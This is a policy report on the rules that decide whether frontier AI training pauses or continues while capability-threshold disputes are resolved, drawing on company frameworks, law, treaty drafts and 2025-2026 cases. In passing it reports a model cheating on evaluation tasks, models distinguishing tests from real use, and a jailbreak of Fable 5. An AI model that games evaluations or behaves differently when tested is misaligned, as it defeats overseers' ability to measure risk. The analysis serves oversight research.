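# Whether frontier AI training continues or pauses while a threshold dispute is resolved

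## What does an interim default decide?

An interim default is a rule that decides whether training of an AI model continues or pauses while the parties to an agreement dispute whether the model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance by a treaty or the charter of a jointly run laboratory, at which stated duties apply. Those duties may include stopping training. A threshold dispute begins when someone reports that a model has reached the threshold, or may have, and a party entitled to object disagrees. It lasts until the final ruling, which can take days or months. If the agreement has no interim default, whoever controls the computers decides whether training continues in the meantime.

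### How training changes a model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a very large network of numerical weights, and developers train it by adjusting those weights. In pretraining, the first stage, they feed the network enormous amounts of text, images and other data until it has picked up broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer sets the model tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or code editor, and rewards it for completing them. Developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing.

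During training, developers save checkpoints, copies of the model from which the run can later resume. This makes stopping easier than it sounds. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a design study for a single government-run programme to build human-level AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes pausing one run as technically uncomplicated and expects the delay to come from getting permission.

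A model in the middle of an RL run is a moving object, and researchers have some idea of how it moves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held back from training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\times\frac{1}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

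C is the amount of computing used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_C is the pass rate after using C. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B measures how steeply the curve climbs. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run, it closely predicted the next 50,000.

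These were small models by frontier standards, and a mathematics score doesn't measure danger. The shape of the curve is also less certain than one good forecast suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits the scores of Qwen3-14B, another small model, with both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fit the observed training well, but they must eventually diverge because the S-curve has a ceiling and the line doesn't. Two people can therefore agree about a model's current performance and still disagree about how it will perform after two more months of training.

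### Why evaluators disagree

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators usually combine automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that a program can mark) with sessions in which specialists push the model against realistic targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds of test for a model with strong hacking skills. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but the testers were concerned that it might have seen the test material in training (contamination), so they built a second benchmark from 20 software flaws disclosed more recently.

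Even a clean score has to be compared with the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes one route to the "Critical" cyber level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". No benchmark specifies how many systems count as "many", and two competent teams could disagree about the number.

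Scoring rules can affect whether a model crosses a threshold just as much. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model had cheated on some tasks. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Under a charter with a 100-hour threshold, whether the model had crossed it would depend on how cheating was scored. METR regards none of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

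Evaluators may also be looking at different things. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, distinguishes three depths of access to a training run: the checkpoints alone, the training data and tasks, and the training process itself. A team with only checkpoints can miss what a team with the training data finds. Results can also depend on which version is tested. According to miclchen's tally in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and tested an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release.

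A model's behaviour under test can also mislead in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. It also notes that it has become more common for models to tell test settings apart from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. Loss-of-control thresholds look the hardest to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't state their safety claims in a way that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

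This can all happen without bad faith, and it will come up more often as more teams gain access to the same company. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, to give them access to checkpoints and training data as each evaluation requires. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

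In a hypothetical case, several states jointly own a laboratory whose charter requires training to stop once a model crosses a capability threshold. On day 40 of a 120-day RL run, one evaluation team reports that the model has crossed the threshold, while a second team examining the same run calls the evidence inconclusive. The final ruling will take some time.

### Three kinds of dispute

In the most familiar dispute, an evaluator reports that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer contests the finding, arguing, for example, that the testers scored cheating incorrectly or read "many" too generously. The developer usually knows the model best and also has the most to lose. It may even employ the evaluator. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing still takes place within the companies that build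 the models.

A dispute can also arise when the evaluator reports no crossing and a member state rejects that report. There is then no official finding to trigger a pause, so the state's challenge would have to do so. If the charter's interim default applies only after evaluators report a crossing, the state cannot get a pause while its challenge is resolved. If any member's objection is enough, every member can halt training by sending a letter. A charter written with only developers' objections in mind probably won't cover this case.

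In the remaining kind of dispute, the evaluators can say only that they cannot rule out that the threshold has been crossed. Developers have already faced this uncertainty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI said much the same about Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. In such a dispute, the parties may accept every test result but disagree about what the agreement requires when a crossing can't be ruled out.

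As a partial remedy, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes setting the level at which staff must report a capability well below the level at which work must stop. An uncertain result near the reporting level would then prompt scrutiny but not a halt. She would also treat clear evidence that a mature science of evaluation cannot arrive in time as sufficient reason to pause. That position is coherent, but it makes the inability to tell a reason to stop, and a developer would certainly want to contest it before signing.

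In the joint laboratory's mixed case, one team says the model has crossed the threshold and the other says it cannot tell. Nobody has said the model is below the threshold.

### The three defaults and the burden of proof

An agreement can choose among three interim defaults. Under the continue default, training goes on until a final ruling stops it, so in the joint laboratory day 41 proceeds as planned. Under an interim halt, the engineers immediately save a checkpoint and stop training until the ruling. A partial freeze stops named activities but allows others, such as safety testing, to continue. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while continuing smaller-scale training and evaluations.

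An order to halt training does not by itself end internal deployment, which is the developer's use of an unreleased model for its own work, including AI research. To halt internal deployment as well, a charter has to cover it explicitly.

A small difference in drafting can decide whether a training run continues while a concern is reviewed. In the main version of Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol, any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk can halt a run immediately, and it stays halted during the review. In a footnote, she considers a variant for projects that fear sabotage by insiders. Under this variant, staff can only request a pause, and the run continues while a compliance or risk team reviews the request, which it must do within a short period.

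An interim default is separate from the burden of proof, which determines who must prove what, and how firmly, to win the final ruling. A charter can combine the two in any way. It can require training to halt immediately on the basis of one report, but still require strong proof that the model crossed the threshold before the halt becomes lasting. If the proof fails, the run resumes from its checkpoint. A charter can also let training continue while requiring the developer to prove, at the final hearing, that the model is below the threshold.

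In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, both settings lean towards stopping. One person's suspicion is enough for the first halt. A longer pause needs more senior approval, and she suggests a written justification within the hour and, if the threat looks credible, referral to the project's board within several more hours. To restart, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing would not pose intolerable risks. Others will want a different combination, and can do so without contradicting themselves. Someone might accept a three-week halt on thin evidence but never a permanent ban, or think that developers should have to prove safety but tolerate another fortnight of training if there is good reason to expect little change in the model.

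The interim default is separate from the question of proof only if the deciding body eventually rules. If the evidence stays inconclusive and the body never rules, the interim default becomes the outcome, whatever the charter says about proof.

### What would preserve the status quo?

Keeping things as they are until the dispute is decided could mean either continuing the training run or pausing it, so both sides can credibly claim to be defending the status quo. If the joint laboratory lets the run continue, it preserves the activity that was under way on day 40, with its staff, schedule and budget, but the model changes every day. Pausing the run keeps the model as it is but interrupts that activity.

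How much the model changes during a dispute depends on where the run stands on its curve. Suppose the dispute begins on day 40 and leads to a new evaluation that takes 22 days, as long as METR's work on GPT-5 took from first checkpoint to preliminary results. The new findings arrive on day 62. Under the equation of Khatri and colleagues, assuming for illustration that computing accrues evenly, B is 2 and C_mid falls on day 40, the model has 50% of its eventual gain when the dispute begins, 71% when the findings arrive and 90% when the run ends. If C_mid falls on day 10 instead, the model goes only from 94% to 97% over the same 22 days, and the continue default comes close to preserving the model as well as the activity. It doesn't when C_mid falls on day 40, because by day 62 the laboratory has already replaced the model that the evaluators report on with a better one.

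The laboratory can save a checkpoint of the day-40 model and leave it untouched for the evaluators while the run continues, so the evidence need not be lost. But a saved copy doesn't stop the laboratory from developing a more capable model. Whether that matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the parties mainly fear what the finished model would do after release, they still have time to act while training continues. But each further day of training may increase the risk in dispute if they fear what a model could do during training or internal deployment.

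## What do existing AI rules and treaty proposals say about the period of a dispute?

Most rules that could stop a frontier training run take effect only after someone with authority has decided that the model crossed a threshold. Few cover the weeks before that decision, when the finding is still disputed. Training therefore usually continues, because nothing requires the developer to stop. The clearest provisions for an interim halt are in proposals that no government has adopted and in one company's rules for security alerts.

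### Company rules that wait for a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, explicitly requires it to stop training in some cases. The policy sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The High threshold mainly restricts release, while the Critical threshold also restricts development. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

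A separate provision requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, so specifying safeguards without building them shouldn't be enough to restart a run. The framework doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together.

Under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can conclude that the model crossed the threshold or that it didn't. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside testers, expert consultation or laboratory studies. The framework sets no deadline for a deep dive and doesn't require training to stop during one.

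OpenAI accepts some duties before a formal determination. If a model appears likely to cross a threshold, the company starts work on the matching safeguards, and a model that it forecasts will reach Critical needs extra protection during development. In effect, training continues by default, with added precautions. In the joint laboratory, the obvious next step would be a deep dive, and training would continue on day 41.

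Such a dispute might never come up, because OpenAI might have no test result from day 40 to contest. The framework requires tests before deployment and covers a checkpoint in mid-development only if OpenAI's forecasts and threat models justify it.

The advisory group can't stop a training run by delaying its advice, either. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The framework expressly denies the group the power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. An adviser who wants more time to examine the evidence therefore has to persuade the leadership or the board to stop training in the meantime.

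This framework may soon be replaced. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 text, OpenAI anticipated updating the framework before any model reached Critical, but it still linked to that text on 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached that level. It was using the same scale on 5 November, when it rated another model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

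Other companies' policies are mostly vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and it wasn't clear who had the final say. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. But a company that only "may consider" pausing after a confirmed crossing has made no commitment about what it will do while the crossing is still disputed.

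### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic once made a firmer promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready before the next capability level. The trigger was missing safeguards, so this wasn't a commitment to halt training while a finding was contested.

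The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the original testing method included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The buffer would still have helped in a dispute, because evaluators could have argued about an early warning while training continued and the model was still some distance from the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation couldn't support a precise one.

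The October 2024 revision also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A developer can't make that case with an inconclusive test. If the joint laboratory had such a rule, the second team's report would not be enough to clear the model. The charter would still need to specify whether training could continue while the laboratory gathered better evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up the unconditional pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations:

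- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then at least match their overall reduction of risk.

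Both commitments depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects it will often lack. Without that evidence, it has to use its judgment, and no duty to delay clearly applies. The commitments also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. A dispute about whether a model could help build a biological weapon wouldn't trigger either commitment. Anthropic acknowledges that even the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

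The commitment for a company in the lead can also end without any new evidence about safety, because it applies only until Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If a competitor made enough progress, Anthropic could therefore restart a paused run while the evaluators still disagreed.

Anthropic remains free to stop in other cases, which the policy has stated explicitly since April 2026. Overall, though, the policy fits the continue default, with a pause at the company's discretion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report. When the policy requires an outside review, Anthropic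 asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers can criticise a decision to continue but have no power to suspend it.

A company can also change its own policy during a dispute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the 2026 change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the document and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments. The essay concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise, and holds Anthropic responsible for that. Under the current rules, the board must approve a revision after consulting the trust, but Anthropic can publish it on the day it takes effect, which gives weak protection to a party relying on a pause.

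Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has some force, but it is much weaker against an interim halt in a charter that binds all the leading developers, because the others would have to stop in the same circumstances.

### Rules that stop work when nobody can tell

OpenAI has an interim halt for unresolved security alarms. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that looks for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

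The engineers don't need to prove that anything went wrong, and if they run out of time, the activity stops. The same approach at the joint laboratory would halt training unless the evaluators could quickly rule out that the threshold had been crossed. But a false security alarm might interrupt one activity for a few hours, whereas a disputed capability finding could stop a 120-day run for weeks. A company could therefore sensibly accept this rule for security alarms and refuse it for capability disputes.

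Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, took a similar approach to late evaluations in its *AGI Readiness Policy* of 2024. The policy set scores on coding benchmarks above which Magic's models would need a full set of dangerous-capability tests. If the models exceeded those scores before the tests were ready, the company would halt further development until the tests were ready. This rule gives a developer that wants to keep training a strong reason to finish the tests. It doesn't help if the tests are ready but two teams interpret the results differently.

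OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 about how the company meets its legal duties, comes closer to covering inconclusive results. It says OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence that they had. It also says some evaluations can help show that a model is below a threshold, but passing them doesn't necessarily mean the model has reached it.

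Combined with the order to halt at Critical, this practice would come close to an interim halt. The company would treat an unresolved finding as a crossing and stop until it had specified the required safeguards. But OpenAI offers the practice as an example of past caution and hasn't promised to resolve every future doubt the same way.

Two later statements depart further from the default of letting training continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Hastings-Woodhouse would require only before a restart. If OpenAI made this a binding rule, a run without adequate documentation would have to stop even if nobody had established that it had crossed a threshold. When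 the paper was published, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice, and it called full safety cases an aspiration.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes an existing requirement that a model pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it goes to outside users. For the joint laboratory, this requirement would resemble a partial freeze, because it would keep the day-40 model out of everyday use by staff while the evaluators argued but wouldn't by itself interrupt the training run.

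### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to having a procedure for classification disputes. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

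The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. A provider that objects can ask for a reassessment, but it needs new reasons and has to wait at least six months after the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. In the meantime it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these duties automatically stops training, so the run can continue while the designation applies.

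Article 93 gives the Commission stronger powers. It can request measures to reduce risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The EU's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. These powers suit a dispute about a product better than one about an unfinished model, because there may be nothing to recall yet.

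California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that violating a framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The Act contains no procedure for suspending training while the parties contest a capability finding, and the threat of a fine doesn't create an interim default if the company's framework lacks one.

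Whether California can enforce a pause at OpenAI depends partly on which document requires it. The instruction to "halt further development" is in the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, while the company has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. The top hacking tier in the Frontier Governance Framework is almost identical to the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but the table of tiers doesn't require OpenAI to stop development. Another passage allows OpenAI to approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it could withhold approval otherwise. This is much less definite than the halt in the voluntary policy, and it leaves some doubt about whether California could fine OpenAI for continuing to train after a Critical finding.

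The same weakness could affect other laws that build on company policies. GovAI describes these policies as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the Californian and European laws. A legislature that wants training to stop during a dispute will probably have to write that rule itself.

### A treaty in which silence can start a run or keep it stopped

The most detailed treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would avoid many capability disputes by limiting computing power. It was written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Some existing models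 already exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, for example, used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An inspector could enforce this limit without deciding whether a model can hack a power station. The researchers concede that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a particularly dangerous model, so they chose a low limit. They also accept substantial losses, including beneficial AI and America's technological lead.

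Capability disputes could still arise over smaller runs. Article IV of the draft treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require a state to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to an international agency before it starts, and to submit the training code and an estimate of the compute involved. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, but states can appeal to its director or the Executive Council if they consider the delay excessive.

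Once training starts, the agency can monitor the run and demand checkpoints. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover a class of training runs, so a finding about one model might stop work on several others. Article IV sets no deadline for lifting the order, and its appeals provision covers slow reviews, not pauses.

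The effect of the agency's inaction therefore depends on the stage of training. A run can start if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but after a pause order it can't resume until the agency gives permission. Training continues between the first worrying result and the order, because monitoring evidence doesn't halt a run automatically. In the joint laboratory, the first team would need to persuade the agency to order a pause, and the laboratory would then need the agency's permission to resume.

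The draft is stricter about runs above the computing limit. A state that discovers one must report it and halt it immediately, and only the agency can approve its resumption. This interim halt has a numerical trigger, though a developer might still dispute the FLOP count.

The earlier proposal *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) suggested that a developer should pause some research and development whenever its model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Other developers would receive a warning and pause related work, and all of them would resume only after meeting safety conditions. This would be a halt, or a partial freeze if the paused activities were narrow enough. It would depend on the participants agreeing that a model had failed, and the joint laboratory's two teams can't agree on that.

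OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 has a related problem because it doesn't identify who would resolve doubts about a developer's safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Taken literally, this would prevent a developer from training past a limit while its safeguards were in doubt. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might play.

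The proposed measurement could cause further disputes. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A reinforcement learning run could therefore make a model much better at difficult tasks without a corresponding change in perplexity, which is meant to show that the model is approaching a limit.

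### Which way a deadlocked vote falls

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a centralised project, a supermajority of the board must approve each checkpoint before the project can proceed, so training halts if the directors can't agree. If the charter instead required a supermajority to stop training, training would continue during the same disagreement.

Suppose the joint laboratory has nine directors and any decision needs six votes, so four directors can block it. If the charter requires a vote to proceed, four directors can halt the run against the wishes of the other five, and if it requires a vote to stop, four can keep the run going. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion, so an undecided director who abstains also supports the default.

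The difference is large when opinion is evenly divided. If the nine directors voted independently and each was equally likely to vote either way, a motion would get at least six votes in 130 of the 512 possible outcomes, or about 25%. Training would therefore continue about 25% of the time if a vote were needed to proceed, and about 75% of the time if a vote were needed to stop. Real directors don't vote at random, and members of the same bloc may vote together, but the two teams' reports could easily split a board.

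The MIRI draft requires a two-thirds majority of its Executive Council for exceptions to the training limits, including exceptions for safety evaluations. Because the council initially has only two members, the United States and China, both would have to approve an exception. If either refused, the limits would stay in place.

Drafters can easily miss this effect because "the board decides by a two-thirds majority" sounds neutral. Before signing, the parties need to know whether the board will vote on a motion to continue or a motion to stop. They also need to know whether training continues until the directors meet, since a vote to proceed changes little during a dispute if the next checkpoint is two months away.

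The table compares the main texts on these points. "None" means that the provisions discussed here set no deadline for resolving a capability dispute.

| Text | What happens to training | Deadline | Who can lift a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Continues until the company finds a Critical crossing, then halts | None | OpenAI's leadership, once it has specified safeguards; the board can reverse its decision |
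| OpenAI's rule for security alerts | The affected activity halts if staff can't rule out a breach | 30 minutes | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Continues, except for delays in two situations that depend on competitors | None | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; losing the lead can also end a delay |
| Magic's 2024 policy | Halts if evaluations aren't ready in time | When models pass the benchmark scores | Magic, once the evaluations are ready |
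| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Continues, with extra duties for the provider | Six months before a provider can request reassessment of a designation | No training halt to lift; the Commission can end the designation |
| California's SB 53 | No interim rule of its own | None | No training halt to lift |
| MIRI draft treaty, run under review | Can't start without approval | 30 days, which the agency can extend | The agency, by approving the run or staying silent |
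| MIRI draft treaty, monitored run | Continues until the agency orders a pause | None | The agency |
| MIRI draft treaty, run above the limit | Halts on discovery | None | The agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's centralised project | Halts if the board can't approve a checkpoint | None | A supermajority of the board |

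## What happened in 2025 and 2026 when findings were unresolved?

Practice has varied more than the written rules suggest. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two later models for 18 days over a finding that the company rejected. Two months later, OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra because it couldn't tell how dangerous the model's hacking skills were.

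These cases are decent evidence of how a company handles its own doubts, and of how one government treated a company it could give orders to. None of them involved rival states, a neutral tribunal or a treaty, so they are much weaker evidence about the joint laboratory, where each member could suspect the others of stalling or racing ahead.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy at the time set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models above the threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft of their weights. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was above the threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the stronger protections. It called them precautionary and provisional,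 and said that it would need more study to determine whether the model was above the threshold.

Nothing stopped while the question was unresolved. The model was finished and customers could use it at once, so the doubt mainly meant extra security work for Anthropic. This arrangement is sensible when the concern is that outsiders might misuse a finished model, because safeguards can hinder them. It also removes most of the urgency to settle the question, since a firm answer would change little.

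In the joint laboratory, the equivalent would be to lock down the day-40 model and continue training, which would not help a member state worried about the day-60 model.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

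Within three days, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government had learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models unless it obtained an export licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

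Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company complied, but argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

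Anthropic later published its own test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one instance, Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

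If that is right, the withdrawal did very little to protect people, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the comparison models, ran the tests and had an interest in restoring its product. Administration officials, by contrast, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Either the two sides were describing different jailbreaks or one of them was wrong.

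Officials also gave different reasons for the controls. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, and said that in their first call officials gave no details and asked only that Fable 5 be taken down within 90 minutes.

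In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, but gave no test results in the exchanges that S&P Global (2026) reported. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

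The reason chosen for a halt affects how it can end. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak fairly quickly, but it could do little about foreign spies' interest in its models, and it could not prove that it was no longer reckless.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the government for the legal basis of the order and the technical evaluations behind it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office, also asked whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June. A charter with an interim halt would need to set out what would lift the halt and who would decide before anyone used it, because afterwards those questions will be answered by the people who ordered the halt.

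The order's legal basis was also shaky. Commerce relied partly on a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies, a power it had never used before, according to an expert consulted by Reuters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules for foreign nationals inside the United States cover the release of technology, but someone prompting Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". A plaintiff challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

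The suspension ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

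Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. In his public announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. The word "now" meant the government could still hold that the danger had passed, and Anthropic that there had been very little of it. Nobody ruled on whether the finding of 12 June was correct.

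The parties also had no agreed threshold. Anthropic points out that governments have no common standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could discover the technique. These criteria are reasonable, but Anthropic based its case in June on the first, so a government might want to weight it differently.

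The case is only an analogy for a training pause, because the order imposed an interim halt on access and didn't tell Anthropic to stop training anything. A similar order would do far more damage at a laboratory owned by several states, where a restriction based on nationality could lock out much of the staff.

Thomas and colleagues also report that in the same month OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, rather than under an order. A developer that agrees to a request has little to appeal.

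### Astra

OpenAI's own staff raised the doubts about Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model was at the Critical level for hacking, and announced this the next day. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about its plans, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

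OpenAI developed the model, evaluated it and judged the results. No party with a right to object contested the conclusion, so the weeks that followed weren't a threshold dispute in the full sense.

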